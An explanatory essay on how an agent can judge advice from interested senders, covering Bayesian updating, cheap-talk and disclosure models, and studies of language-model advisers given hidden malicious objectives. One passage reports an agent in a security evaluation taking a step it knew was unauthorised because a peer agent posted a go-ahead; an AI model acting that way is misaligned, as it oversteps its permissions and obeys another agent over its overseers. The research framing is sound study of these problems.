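# How an agent can tell credible information from disinformation by reasoning about the sender's interests

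## Judging messages from interested senders when the facts cannot be checked

People, firms and software agents often act on claims they cannot check, and many of those claims come from parties who benefit from being believed. One way to decide how far to believe such a claim is to consider what its source wants and ask whether the source would have said the same thing if it were false. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have long studied this inference. It now also matters in practice for artificial intelligence, because agents that run on language models read one another's messages and act on them.

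Suppose a purchasing agent, a program that shops for its owner, is looking for the best deal among four listings for used laptops. A second agent tells it that listing B is the best. The purchasing agent can't inspect the laptops, and it doesn't know who runs the adviser or on what terms. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar case. The researchers put a real scam among real listings from two online marketplaces and had a second language model advise the buyer while pursuing a helpful or malicious objective that the buyer could not see.

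The adviser is the *sender*, which issues a message. The purchasing agent is the *receiver*, which must decide how far to believe the message. Each has *interests*, which are what it gains or loses from each action the receiver might take. The adviser may benefit when the buyer does, or it may collect a commission if listing B sells, whatever the laptop's condition. Such a commission is an *incentive*, a specific reward the sender gets if the receiver acts as the message suggests.

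The *prior* is the probability the receiver gives the claim "B is the best" before the message arrives. With four listings and nothing to tell them apart, the prior is 1 in 4. The *posterior* is the probability the receiver gives the claim after taking the message into account.

### What a recommendation is worth

The receiver needs two numbers to get from prior to posterior. How probable is this message from this sender if the claim is true? And how probable is the same message if the claim is false? The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule does the rest:

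posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose first that the adviser has no stake in the sale and knows laptops well. It names the best listing nine times in ten and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other three. If B is the best, it names B with probability 0.9. If B is not the best, it names B with probability 0.1/3, or about 0.033. The adviser is therefore 27 times as likely to name B when B is the best as when it is not. B's initial probability of 1 in 4 is odds of 1 to 3, so the recommendation raises the odds to 9 to 1, and the receiver should be 90% confident that B is the best.

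Now suppose the adviser earns a commission on B. It names B 95% of the time when B is best and 90% of the time when it isn't, because a poor laptop is slightly harder to praise. The ratio falls to 1.06 and the posterior is 26%, one percentage point above the prior.

| What the receiver believes about the adviser | Chance it names B if B is best | Chance it names B if B is not best | Likelihood ratio | Posterior that B is best |
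|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stake, knows laptops | 0.90 | 0.033 | 27 | 90% |
| Commission on B | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 26% |
| Even chance of either | 0.925 | 0.467 | 1.98 | 40% |

The last row is closer to the usual case, in which the receiver doesn't know what kind of adviser it faces. Even with a 50% chance that the adviser is honest and expert, B is more likely than not to be the wrong choice. The recommendation is also evidence about the adviser. An adviser with no stake would name B only a quarter of the time, because that is how often B is the best choice, while an adviser on commission would name it about 91% of the time. Hearing B named therefore raises the probability that the adviser is on commission from 50% to about 78%.

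These figures are invented, but they show what makes a message credible. A *credible message* is one that a sender with these interests would be much more likely to send if it were true than if it were false. A confident tone or a detailed pitch adds nothing if the sender could produce it just as easily for a bad laptop. The ratio of the two likelihoods can also drop below 1, which makes the message evidence against its own claim. In the malicious condition of the test by Robinson and colleagues, the adviser was told to steer the buyer away from the best listing or towards the worst, and a buyer who knew that could rule out whatever the adviser praised. A buyer can learn more from a known enemy than from a salesman who praises the same listing every time, at least until the enemy works out that the buyer is doing the opposite of what it recommends.

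Nearly all the difficulty lies in estimating the two probabilities, not in the arithmetic. The receiver has to infer them from what it thinks the sender knows and wants, which requires *theory of mind*, the attribution of beliefs and goals to others.

### Four causes of a misleading message

The adviser may recommend the wrong laptop, B, through honest error, because it has misread a specification and believes B is the best. It may be indifferent, recommending B because it earns money from B, without knowing or caring which laptop is best. It may lie, knowing that C is better. Or it may select facts, mentioning B's new battery and low price, both real, but leaving out the cracked hinge.

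A sender's indifference to the truth is easy to overlook because its messages are often true. The adviser on commission in the calculation above is indifferent in this way, and its message is true whenever B happens to be the best laptop. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) trace the problem to an asymmetry in communication. The listener hopes for true and relevant information, while the communicator hopes to produce an effect in the listener and, from its own point of view, should choose whatever message is most likely to do so, true or false. The paper adds that when a truth and a falsehood would work equally well, counting long-term effects on reputation, the truth is usually easier to manage. An interested sender therefore has no general preference for falsehood, and how often its messages are true depends on how often the truth serves its purpose.

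Selection is harder to catch, since a receiver that checks every statement will find nothing wrong. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, a survey of research on how people and software agents interact, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) note that selective disclosure can change a recipient's decision even when every disclosed fact is true. The receiver can still apply the likelihood question to the choice of facts. How probable is a message that mentions the battery and price but not the casing if the laptop is sound, and how probable is it if the hinge has cracked? A seller with a sound laptop would probably have mentioned its condition, so the omission counts against B. This assumes the sender knew about the casing.

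*Disinformation* is content meant to mislead, whether by false statements or by selected true ones. *Misinformation* is false content without that intent, including honest errors and the false claims of an indifferent sender. Either can lead a buyer to choose the wrong laptop.

### Competence and motivation

These four causes involve two separate judgements about a source. Sperber and colleagues define a reliable informant as one that is competent, meaning it has genuine information on the topic, and benevolent, meaning it intends to share that information with this audience. Honest error is a failure of competence, and the other three causes are failures of benevolence. Benevolence also comes in degrees. A weight λ between 0 and 1 can express how much the sender values the receiver's outcome relative to its own, so that a sender with λ = 1 cares only how the buyer fares and one with λ =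 0 cares only about its commission.

Both qualities vary with the occasion. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whom you can generally trust on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. She knows just as much about prints when she is selling, and only her stake has changed.

Incompetence and bias can look identical in a single message. A recommendation from an adviser who knows nothing and names listings at random has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, and one from the expert on commission has a ratio close to 1. Without the commission, the expert becomes worth hearing, while the ignorant adviser is still useless. A long record of good advice on sales where the adviser had nothing to gain is good evidence of its competence but rather weak evidence of how it will behave when somebody pays it. Mirsky and colleagues describe some computational models of trust that make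 the same distinction, with separate beliefs about a partner's competence and its willingness to cooperate.

Evidence on people suggests that a receiver cannot easily replace reasoning about motive with looking for signs of lying. Sperber and colleagues review studies in which observers found it hard to detect lies from non-verbal behaviour, even with training and even when the liars were three years old. They conclude that the field needs research on how people adjust trust to the situation, the speaker and the topic more than it needs further work on lie detection. Children begin making such adjustments early. Three-year-olds seem to prefer informants who are both benevolent and competent, and by age four children can predict that a dishonest informant will provide false information.

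*Vigilance* is the capacity to accept reliable messages and reject misleading ones by assessing their source and content. It differs from general distrust, since an agent that rejects every message avoids deception but learns nothing from others. Sperber and colleagues compare vigilance to walking through a crowd, where people move at ease among strangers because everyone pays some attention to where others are going.

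Psychologists disagree about whether this monitoring runs all the time. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues gave participants statements about the meaning of Hopi words, each followed by a signal that it was true or false, and distracted some participants during the signal. The distracted participants tended to remember false statements as true, which Gilbert took as evidence that people accept statements first and examine them later. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov later weakened that interpretation by showing that automatic acceptance disappeared when a statement's falsity would matter to the participants, as with the claim that a certain man is a good father. Sperber and colleagues also object that any agent, human or not, that examines messages only when circumstances call for it must already be monitoring the circumstances. Their objection doesn't establish how much monitoring is enough, and they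 grant that no failsafe method exists for weeding out all the misinformation and nothing else.

### Two kinds of missing truth

*Ground truth* is an independent record of whether a message was true, or of whether its sender meant to deceive. A receiver may lack either record or both.

Sometimes the buyer can check the claim later, by seeing whether the laptop works when it arrives. Even then the buyer has tested only part of what the adviser wrote, because "the best of the four" is a comparison and the other three laptops went to other people. If B turns out to be decent, the buyer may never learn that C was better.

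Learning whether a claim was true may not reveal the sender's intent. Suppose the buyer starts with even odds on a commission and later learns for certain that B was the best. An adviser on commission would have named B with probability 0.95 and an honest expert with probability 0.90, so the good outcome raises the probability of a commission only from 50% to 51%. Learning that B was not the best would raise it to 96%, but that figure assumes that an honest adviser seldom errs. If an honest adviser picked the best listing just 40% of the time, the probability would be 82%. A buyer who doesn't know how often honest advisers are wrong can't tell which figure applies.

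Laboratory researchers can know what an adviser intends if they write its instructions, as Robinson and colleagues did. An agent in a real market doesn't have those instructions, and an adviser that misleads on purpose has an incentive to call its bad advice a mistake.

### The problem in cooperative AI

This problem arises in cooperative AI, the study of how people and machines can improve their joint welfare, whenever agents have *mixed motives*, meaning that their interests partly overlap. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) compares communication at different degrees of shared interest. When interests are fully shared, the parties still need a common language and enough bandwidth, but neither has a reason to mislead. When interests are fully opposed, communication collapses, because any message one side wants heard is one the other does not want to hear.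 In between, talk can benefit both sides, and the basic obstacle is the incentive to deceive and the risk of being deceived. How much they can then convey through *cheap talk*, messages that senders give up nothing to send and that nobody can verify, depends on how closely their interests align.

Several personal assistants, each working for a different person, could quickly find the best hour for a meeting if they all reported their constraints truthfully. Mirsky and colleagues point out that participants may misrepresent those constraints to get a more convenient arrangement. If the assistants believe every report, whoever exaggerates most gets their way. Disbelieving every report also does harm, though less visibly, because someone who really cannot make Thursday has no way to convince the others, and the group may pick Thursday.

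Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, include both losses in a wider list of what can go wrong among AI agents. Private information can lead to miscoordination, deception and conflict, and agents that struggle to trust each other can miss out on mutual gains. They also argue that aligning each agent with its own user is not enough to prevent conflict when the users' interests diverge. If the laptop adviser works for the seller, for example, it may be perfectly aligned with the seller, and the buyer's agent still has no reason to take its word. One possible remedy is to make private information easier to verify. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Information Asymmetries and Transparency*, a call for research proposals, seeks work on how agents could conditionally reveal and verify what they know.

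Agents can misjudge instructions as well as claims about the world. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation inside OpenAI, an agent recognised a step as unauthorised but took it after another agent posted a go-ahead, which it treated as authorisation. A peer that cannot authorise anything can post "go" whether or not anyone has given permission, so the likelihood ratio of such a message is close to 1.

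## How much a sender with different interests can credibly say

The laptop adviser on commission conveys almost nothing, because it praises listing B whatever the truth, while an expert with no stake can convey all it knows. Most senders fall between the two. A repair shop, for example, wants its customer to have a working laptop but would also like the customer to spend a bit more than the job requires. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard model of how much such a sender can convey.

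### Cheap talk with a biased sender

Suppose a buyer asks the shop how much to spend on refurbishing a used laptop. The right amount is a number t between 0 and 1, which economists call the state. The shop has opened the case and knows t, but the buyer knows only that every value is equally likely. The shop sends a cheap-talk message, and the buyer then chooses an amount a to spend. The buyer's loss is (a − t)² and the shop's is (a − t − b)², so the buyer wants to spend t, while the shop wants the buyer to spend t + b. Both sides know b, which is called the shop's *bias*.

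Let b be 0.1. If the buyer took the shop's figures at face value, a shop that found 0.5 worth of work would say 0.6. If the buyer learned to subtract 0.1, the shop would say 0.7. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) points out that this makes the shop's word worthless only if a meaningful message must have a precise meaning. If the buyer acts on only a few broad messages, the shop may find that even the smallest exaggeration available is too big to be worth making.

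Say the shop has two messages, "small job" for any t below some cutoff c and "big job" for any t above it. A receiver with squared losses does best by choosing the average of the states that the message leaves open. After "small job" the buyer therefore spends c/2, and after "big job" it spends (1 + c)/2. For the shop to use the messages this way, a shop that finds t exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between them, which means that its preferred amount, c + b, lies halfway between the two responses:

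c + b = ½ [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = c/2 + ¼, and so c = ½ − 2b

With b = 0.1 the cutoff is 0.3, and the buyer spends 0.15 after "small job" and 0.65 after "big job". At t = 0.3 the shop would like the buyer to spend 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either response, so either message suits it equally. At t = 0.25 the shop would like 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it prefers to say "small job". At t = 0.35 it would like 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so it prefers "big job". No shop gains by sending the wrong message, so the buyer can believe both messages.

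A third message would not be credible. Applying the same indifference condition at every cutoff makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. With b = 0.1, three intervals would have lengths x, x + 0.4 and x + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 however small x is.

As the bias b grows, the cutoff falls, reaching 0 at b = 0.25. Beyond that point, even a shop that finds nothing wrong with the laptop would rather have the buyer spend 0.5 than 0. Every shop then says "big job", so the buyer learns nothing and spends 0.5 whatever it hears. In general, N different messages can be credible only if b is below 1/(2N(N − 1)), a rule that *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) states as a list of thresholds. The table applies this rule to several biases, and its last column compares the buyer's expected loss with its loss when it hears nothing.

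| Bias b | Most messages that can survive | Cutoffs | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 16% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 32% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 37% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 42% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 73% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 100% |

A conflict of interest therefore limits precision well before it prevents communication. Any bias above zero rules out exact reports, but a shop with a bias of 0.1 can still spare the buyer nearly two-thirds of the loss from having no information. Messages are also more precise at the end of the scale the sender likes less. "Small job" narrows t to an interval of length 0.3 and "big job" only to one of length 0.7, so a receiver learns more when a sender says something it would rather not say.

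The commission adviser fails for a different reason from a shop with a large b. The adviser wants the buyer to choose B in every state. Sobel (2007) explains in *Signaling Games*, a survey of the field, that cheap talk can convey information only if senders with different information want the receiver to take different actions. If they all want the same action, they all send whatever message produces it. Farrell and Rabin give the example of a job applicant, Sally. If she would enjoy a demanding job only if she has high ability, she can credibly tell the employer how able she is. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless of her ability, the employer learns nothing from her claim to high ability, even if it is true.

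Sobel also describes a way round the limit. A sender with something to say about several matters can sometimes rank them credibly even when it can't credibly put a number on any of them. A shop that would like the buyer to overspend equally on the battery and the screen has no reason to lie about which needs more work. (A second sender with a different bias can also help.)

An audience can also reduce how much a sender can credibly say. In an example from *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games*, a sender with a bias of δ in private has an effective bias of δ + δ² when a witness is listening, because the sender cares what the witness concludes. If δ is 0.22, the sender can convey two messages in private but only one in front of the witness.

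### How far real senders follow the model

The informative outcome is an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone. It is never the only equilibrium. If the buyer ignores the shop, the shop has no reason to make its messages informative, and if they are uninformative, the buyer is right to ignore them. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, and it exists even when both sides want the same thing. Crawford and Sobel show that, under further assumptions, the equilibrium with the most messages is better on average for both sides than any other. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the original proof, but the description of the equilibria still holds.

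People convey less as their interests diverge from the receiver's, but in laboratory tests they often reveal more than even the most informative equilibrium predicts, according to the literature review in *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own experiment put eight language models in the sender's position. Each model was given the state, the bias and the payoff rule, and sent a short message. With a bias of 0.12, the messages removed about 82% of the receiver's uncertainty about the state, against 18% in the most informative equilibrium. These figures exclude one model that broke the message format too often. Most models reported the state plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports fell within 0.002 of that sum.

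The models' near-complete candour doesn't show that they are honest, because the experiment doesn't show what they would do if vagueness gave them a higher payoff. The receiver was a statistical program fitted to each model's own messages, so it could subtract a constant exaggeration and recover the state. Against such a receiver, the vague equilibrium messages would have given the sender a lower payoff than candour did. Hasani Balyani and colleagues also told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has. The four reasoning models then stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias, and the four others practically never did. The researchers acknowledge that the formula is probably in the models' training data, so the models may have been recalling it. Even so, at least some models can produce strategically vague messages when prompted.

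### Claims about the sender's own plans

A claim about what the sender will do differs from a claim about a laptop because the sender can still change its mind, and the receiver's response may affect whether it does. Farrell and Rabin offer two tests for such claims. A message is *self-signalling* if the sender wants the receiver to believe it when it is true but not when it is false. It is *self-committing* if, once the receiver believes it, the sender has an incentive to do what it said.

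Two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, want to have dinner together and can choose from several restaurants. Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2." She wants Roberto to believe her if she is going there, but not if she is going somewhere else. If he believes her, he will go to Eatery 2, and then she will want to go there too. The message passes both tests, so he can rely on it.

A promise to work hard on a joint project can be neither self-signalling nor self-committing. Farrell and Rabin give an example with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each partner does better by slacking whatever the other does. Susan wants her partner Roberto to work hard whether or not she plans to, so she has reason to promise hard work even if she intends to slack, and the promise isn't self-signalling. It isn't self-committing either, because she still does better by slacking if he believes her.

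Economists disagree about whether a message that passes only one test is credible. Suppose two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, must each choose between stag and rabbits. If both hunt stag they get 9 each, and if both hunt rabbits they get 7 each. If only one hunts stag, she gets nothing and the other gets 8, because she has the rabbits to herself. Artemis says she will hunt stag. If Calliope believes her and also hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it, so the message is self-committing. But if Artemis has already decided to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to believe her, because she gets 8 if Calliope hunts stag and 7 if Calliope hunts rabbits. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that Calliope therefore learns nothing from the message. Farrell and Rabin find his argument forceful but suspect that talking would still do a good deal to get both hunters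 to choose stag.

Part of the disagreement is about when Artemis makes up her mind. If she chose rabbits before speaking, Aumann is right that her words carry no information about that choice. If she is still undecided, her statement can make stag the better plan for her because Calliope might act on it. Calliope would want to know which case she is in and how much she would lose by wrongly trusting Artemis. Hunting stag instead of rabbits gains Calliope only 1 if Artemis keeps her word (9 against 8) and loses her 7 if Artemis doesn't, so she should hunt stag only if she is more than 87.5% confident that Artemis will too.

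### Evidence that a sender can show or hide

The discussion so far has assumed that the sender can say anything. Often, though, it holds evidence that it can withhold but can't fake, such as a diagnostic report or an audited account. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of such evidence to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981. Their central result is that a sceptical receiver may be able to make the sender reveal everything.

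Suppose a laptop has quality 1, 2, 3 or 4, each equally likely, and the seller has a report that proves its quality. The seller can show the report or stay silent, and the buyer pays whatever quality it expects. If every seller stayed silent, the buyer would pay the average, 2.5. A seller with a quality 4 laptop can get more by showing its report. A silent seller's laptop must then have quality 1, 2 or 3, so the buyer pays a silent seller only 2. Now a seller with a quality 3 laptop gains by showing its report, and the amount a silent seller gets falls to 1.5. A seller with a quality 2 laptop then shows its report too. That leaves only quality 1, so the buyer should treat silence as proof that the quality is 1. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

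Silence isn't always a sign of bad news. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks an employer should pursue, but she would rather be hired as a manager than reveal the answer and get a worse-paid job. She would stay silent whichever task was right, so the employer can't infer the right task from her silence. Unravelling requires a sender that would have disclosed good news.

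It also needs the receiver to be sure that the sender has the evidence. Ronald Dye, an accounting theorist, studied what happens when it can't be. Let the seller lack a report half the time, for innocent reasons and with no way to prove it. Suppose that sellers who do have a report hide it when the quality is 1 or 2. Out of 100 sellers, 50 are silent because they have no report, and their laptops average 2.5. Another 25 are silent because they are hiding a 1 or a 2, and theirs average 1.5. The buyer's estimate after silence is then

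(50 × 2.5 + 25 × 1.5) / 75 ≈ 2.17

A seller with quality 2 does better by staying silent, since 2.17 is more than 2, and a seller with quality 3 does better by showing its report. The assumption about who hides is therefore consistent with each seller's interests. Two-thirds of the silent sellers in this example have no report, and the sellers of poor laptops benefit because buyers can't tell the two groups apart. If fewer than a third of all sellers lacked a report, sellers with quality 2 would show theirs again, but sellers with quality 1 would keep hiding theirs as long as some sellers had none. A receiver can therefore gain a good deal from a rule that every seller must have a report, even if the rule doesn't require anyone to show it.

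Most senders have more than one piece of evidence. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) gives the example of a firm with so many performance measures that the market can never be certain it has disclosed everything relevant. When a sender can choose which items to show, each favorable item is also weaker evidence. Suppose a sound laptop passes any given check with probability 0.8 and a poor one with probability 0.4. If the seller ran a single check and had to report the result, a pass would be twice as likely from a sound laptop as from a poor one. If the seller ran five independent checks and showed only one pass, a sound laptop would almost always have a pass to show, and a poor one would have one 92% of the time. The likelihood ratio drops from 2 to 1.08, even though the buyer sees the same certificate in both cases.

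A few unfavourable items don't prove that a sender has been candid. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) finds that a sender with a large stock of data does about as well as it can by claiming a better state than the real one and showing data that looks typical of that better state. A seller of mediocre laptops, for example, would select customer reviews with about the same share of complaints as a good laptop gets. The paper also finds that extra data helps such a sender even if the data is uninformative, which gives the sender a reason to collect too much.

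### Choosing which test to run

A sender can mislead without hiding any result if it chooses the test. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow illustrated this in 2011 with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge starts with a 0.3 probability that the defendant is guilty and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor always wants a conviction and chooses the investigation, but must report its result truthfully. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

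Without an investigation, the judge would always acquit. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases, but the prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate one. If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, the investigation can return "guilty" for all 30 and for 30 of the 70 innocent defendants, and "innocent" for the other 40. A defendant with a "guilty" result then has an even chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so the judge convicts 60 of the 100.

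The investigation didn't reduce the judge's errors, even though the judge reasoned correctly and nobody lied. With it, the judge wrongly convicts 30 people in 100, and without it the judge would have wrongly acquitted 30. If the judge could credibly insist on a 90% probability of guilt, the prosecutor's best investigation would flag only about 3 innocent defendants along with the 30 guilty. A buyer shown a benchmark that the seller selected is in a similar position, and it would help the buyer to ask how often a bad laptop would pass it.

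The freedom to choose a test doesn't always hurt the receiver. *On the Price of Transparency* (2023) considers a version of the repair-shop game in which the shop can commit in advance to a way of reporting. The shop then commits to the exact truth, despite its bias. Vagueness hurts the shop as well as the buyer, because both dislike spending that doesn't match the real state of the laptop. With b = 0.1, the shop's expected loss is about 0.04 with two messages and 0.01 with full honesty. The prosecutor, by contrast, benefits from vagueness because a conviction at a 50% probability of guilt is worth as much to it as one at 100%.

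The prosecutor's result also assumes that the sender can't run further tests in secret. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who commits publicly to one experiment, then privately runs others and discloses only the results it likes. If the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many extra experiments the sender can run, and if disclosing some of them selectively could help the sender, then the sender can no longer do as well as it would with the public experiment alone, because the receiver allows for hidden results. The prosecutor in the example doesn't face this problem, because an "innocent" result is conclusive and a "guilty" one already wins the conviction.

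### Whether people allow for what is missing

Unravelling depends on receivers assuming the worst when a sender stays silent. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, a laboratory experiment in which senders could disclose a number or withhold it. Senders mostly disclosed good numbers and withheld bad ones, and receivers were not sceptical enough about the withheld numbers. When receivers are this lenient, a sender with bad news does better by keeping quiet, so unravelling stops partway even though everyone knows that the sender has the information.

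Omission is harder to judge when the receiver isn't sure what the sender could have disclosed. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes a firm that sells in Boston and New York but gives investors figures for New York only. An investor who knows about the Boston branch can ask why its figures are missing, but one who thinks the firm operates only in New York will take the presentation as complete.

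A sender who chooses what to show from a larger pool of evidence can mislead by selecting the most favourable pieces or by holding evidence back. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately in an experiment and found that selection was often the greater distortion. The theory's main predictions held up, except that some senders seemed averse to deceiving and revealed more than would have served them. Senders also over-reveal in cheap-talk experiments, so a receiver who assumes a purely selfish sender will sometimes be too suspicious.

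In a randomised experiment, Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) found that falsehoods were no more persuasive than selected facts (*Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*). If that finding holds widely, a deceiver has little reason to risk a checkable lie.

The likelihood question from the laptop example also applies to a speaker's wording. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues) gives the example of an investigator, funded by a drug company, who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. The paper treats the listener's defence as Bayesian reasoning. For illustration, suppose the listener considers it equally likely that no patients, a minority or a majority improved. Taken literally, "some patients improved" rules out only the first possibility and leaves an even chance of a majority. But a funded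 investigator would usually say "most" if that were true. If the investigator would always say "some" when a minority had improved, but only one time in five when a majority had, the chance of a majority falls to 17%.

The listener can make this calculation only if they know that the investigator wants the drug to look good. An investigator known to want the drug to fail might say "some" to hide that most patients had improved, and the same true sentence would then be good news about the drug.

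### What the receiver has to know already

All these models assume the receiver knows a lot. The buyer knows the repair shop's exact bias and that the shop has seen the true state. The judge knows how the investigation works. In Dye's model, the buyer can't tell whether a particular seller has a report but knows how many sellers lack one. Each side also knows how the other will respond, and they share a language. Farrell and Rabin argue that a common language matters because people start from the usual meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Two agents that have never dealt with each other may share little besides a language. Mirsky and colleagues therefore warn that anyone applying such models to AI agents has to check the models' assumptions about utilities, information and available actions. The agents that Robinson and colleagues tested, for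 example, did not know their adviser's aims.

Underestimating the repair shop's bias increases the buyer's expected loss. Suppose the buyer believes that b is 0.1 and so spends 0.65 whenever it hears "big job", but the shop's real bias is 0.3. The shop then says "big job" whenever t is above 0.1, and the buyer's expected loss is about 0.071. This is more than twice the 0.031 the buyer was counting on, though still a little less than the 0.083 it would lose by ignoring the shop. If the real bias is 0.4 or more, the shop says "big job" every time and the expected loss rises to 0.106, so the buyer would do better to ignore the shop.

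## Discounting advice by what the sender stands to gain

The models of cheap talk and disclosure describe what messages can mean once sender and receiver have fully adapted to each other. A purchasing agent that has one recommendation, and knows the adviser earns a bonus on it, has the narrower problem of deciding how much the bonus should lower its confidence. In *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024) offer a way to calculate this from what each side gains and how benevolent the sender is.

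### Listeners who reason about speakers

The model grew out of research on how listeners understand more than a sentence literally states. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, treated the listener as someone who asks why the speaker chose this word over the others available, an approach that became the *rational speech act* framework. Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, illustrate it with three faces: one with a hat and glasses, one with glasses only, and one with neither. A speaker who can mention only a hat or glasses says, "My friend has glasses." Literally, that fits two faces equally well, but a speaker whose friend wore the hat would more often have mentioned the hat, because only one face has one. If speakers favour each word in proportion to how far it narrows the choice, a speaker with the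 hatted friend would say "glasses" only a third of the time. The listener should then be 75% confident that the friend is the one with glasses only.

This inference depends on the speaker trying to help. In *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues widened the speaker's aims to include the listener's actions as well as beliefs. In an example from *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021), a speaker who thinks only about the listener's next action might say "Cross after that car passes!" That speaker still wants the listener to cross safely.

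In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) asked 723 participants to judge whether five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, averaged more or less than 5 inches. A contestant who could see all five showed the judge one stick, and everyone knew which verdict would earn the contestant a reward. The researchers had also asked participants which stick such a contestant would show. Two-thirds expected the strongest evidence available. When these participants saw weak evidence, such as a 6-inch stick from a contestant arguing for "longer", they leaned towards the opposite verdict, with an average rating of 34.7, where 50 is neutral. The other third averaged 50.1. People evidently differ in whether they treat a speaker as an advocate, even when they know what the speaker stands to gain.

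Most models in this tradition assume a fully cooperative speaker, and models of lying usually assume a fully adversarial one. Oktar and colleagues wanted to model speakers who are partly helpful and partly self-interested, as most advisers are.

### From the sender's interests to the receiver's belief

In the model, the sender puts a value on each action the receiver could take:

R_Joint(a) = λ·R_L(a) + (1 − λ)·R_S(a)

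Here a is an action, such as buying laptop A. R_L(a) is what the receiver, or listener, gains from that action, and R_S(a) is what the sender gains. As before, λ is the sender's benevolence, and a sender with λ = 0.5 cares equally about both gains.

The sender then chooses a message u with probability

P_S(u) ∝ exp[β · Σ_a R_Joint(a) · π(a | u)]

The term π(a | u) is the probability that a naive listener, who takes messages at face value, performs action a after hearing u. Multiplying it by the joint reward and summing over all actions gives the reward the sender can expect from the message. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the probabilities of all possible messages add up to 1. Under this rule, called a *softmax*, the sender is more likely to choose messages that serve it better. The number β sets how consistently it does so. At β = 0 the sender picks messages at random, and when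 β is very large the sender almost always picks the best one.

The receiver works backwards from the message:

P(R_L | u) ∝ P_S(u | R_L, R_S, λ) · P(R_L) · P(R_S) · P(λ)

P(R_L) is the receiver's prior about which actions would be good for it. P(R_S) and P(λ) are its priors about the sender's gains and benevolence, and a receiver that doesn't know λ has to average over the possible values. If it knows both the bonus and λ, those two priors drop out, leaving Bayes' rule. This improves on the earlier laptop calculation because the chance that an adviser on commission would praise a poor laptop now follows from the adviser's interests instead of being assumed.

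### A choice between two laptops

This simplified example uses invented numbers, with β set to 4. Either laptop A or laptop B is better for the buyer by 1 unit, with equal probability. The adviser knows which is better and expects the buyer to follow its advice.

With λ = 0.5 and no bonus, recommending the better laptop is worth 0.5 to the adviser and recommending the worse one is worth nothing. The softmax gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−4 × 0.5)), or 0.88, that the adviser recommends the better one. The adviser has no other reason to favour either laptop, so the buyer can be 88% confident that the laptop it names is the better one.

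The adviser now earns a bonus of 1 if the buyer chooses A. The bonus and the buyer's gain from the better product are each worth 0.5 to the adviser. If A is better, recommending A is worth 1 to the adviser and recommending B is worth 0, so it recommends A with probability 0.98. If B is better, either recommendation is worth 0.5, so it recommends A half the time. After hearing "A", the buyer's confidence that A is better is 0.98/(0.98 + 0.50), or 0.66.

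| Adviser | Message | Chance of message if A is better | Chance of message if B is better | Probability that the advice is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5, no bonus | "A" | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| λ = 0.5, bonus on A | "A" | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| λ = 0.1, bonus on A | "A" | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| λ = 0.9, bonus on A | "A" | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| λ = 0.5, bonus on A | "B" | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

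With the bonus, the adviser names A 98% of the time when A is better, whatever its benevolence. The bonus does its harm when B is better, and the amount of harm depends on the adviser's benevolence. An adviser with λ = 0.9 would be 97% reliable without the bonus, and the bonus lowers that by only about one percentage point. An adviser with λ = 0.1 is right only 60% of the time even without the bonus, because it cares so little about the outcome that it chooses almost at random.

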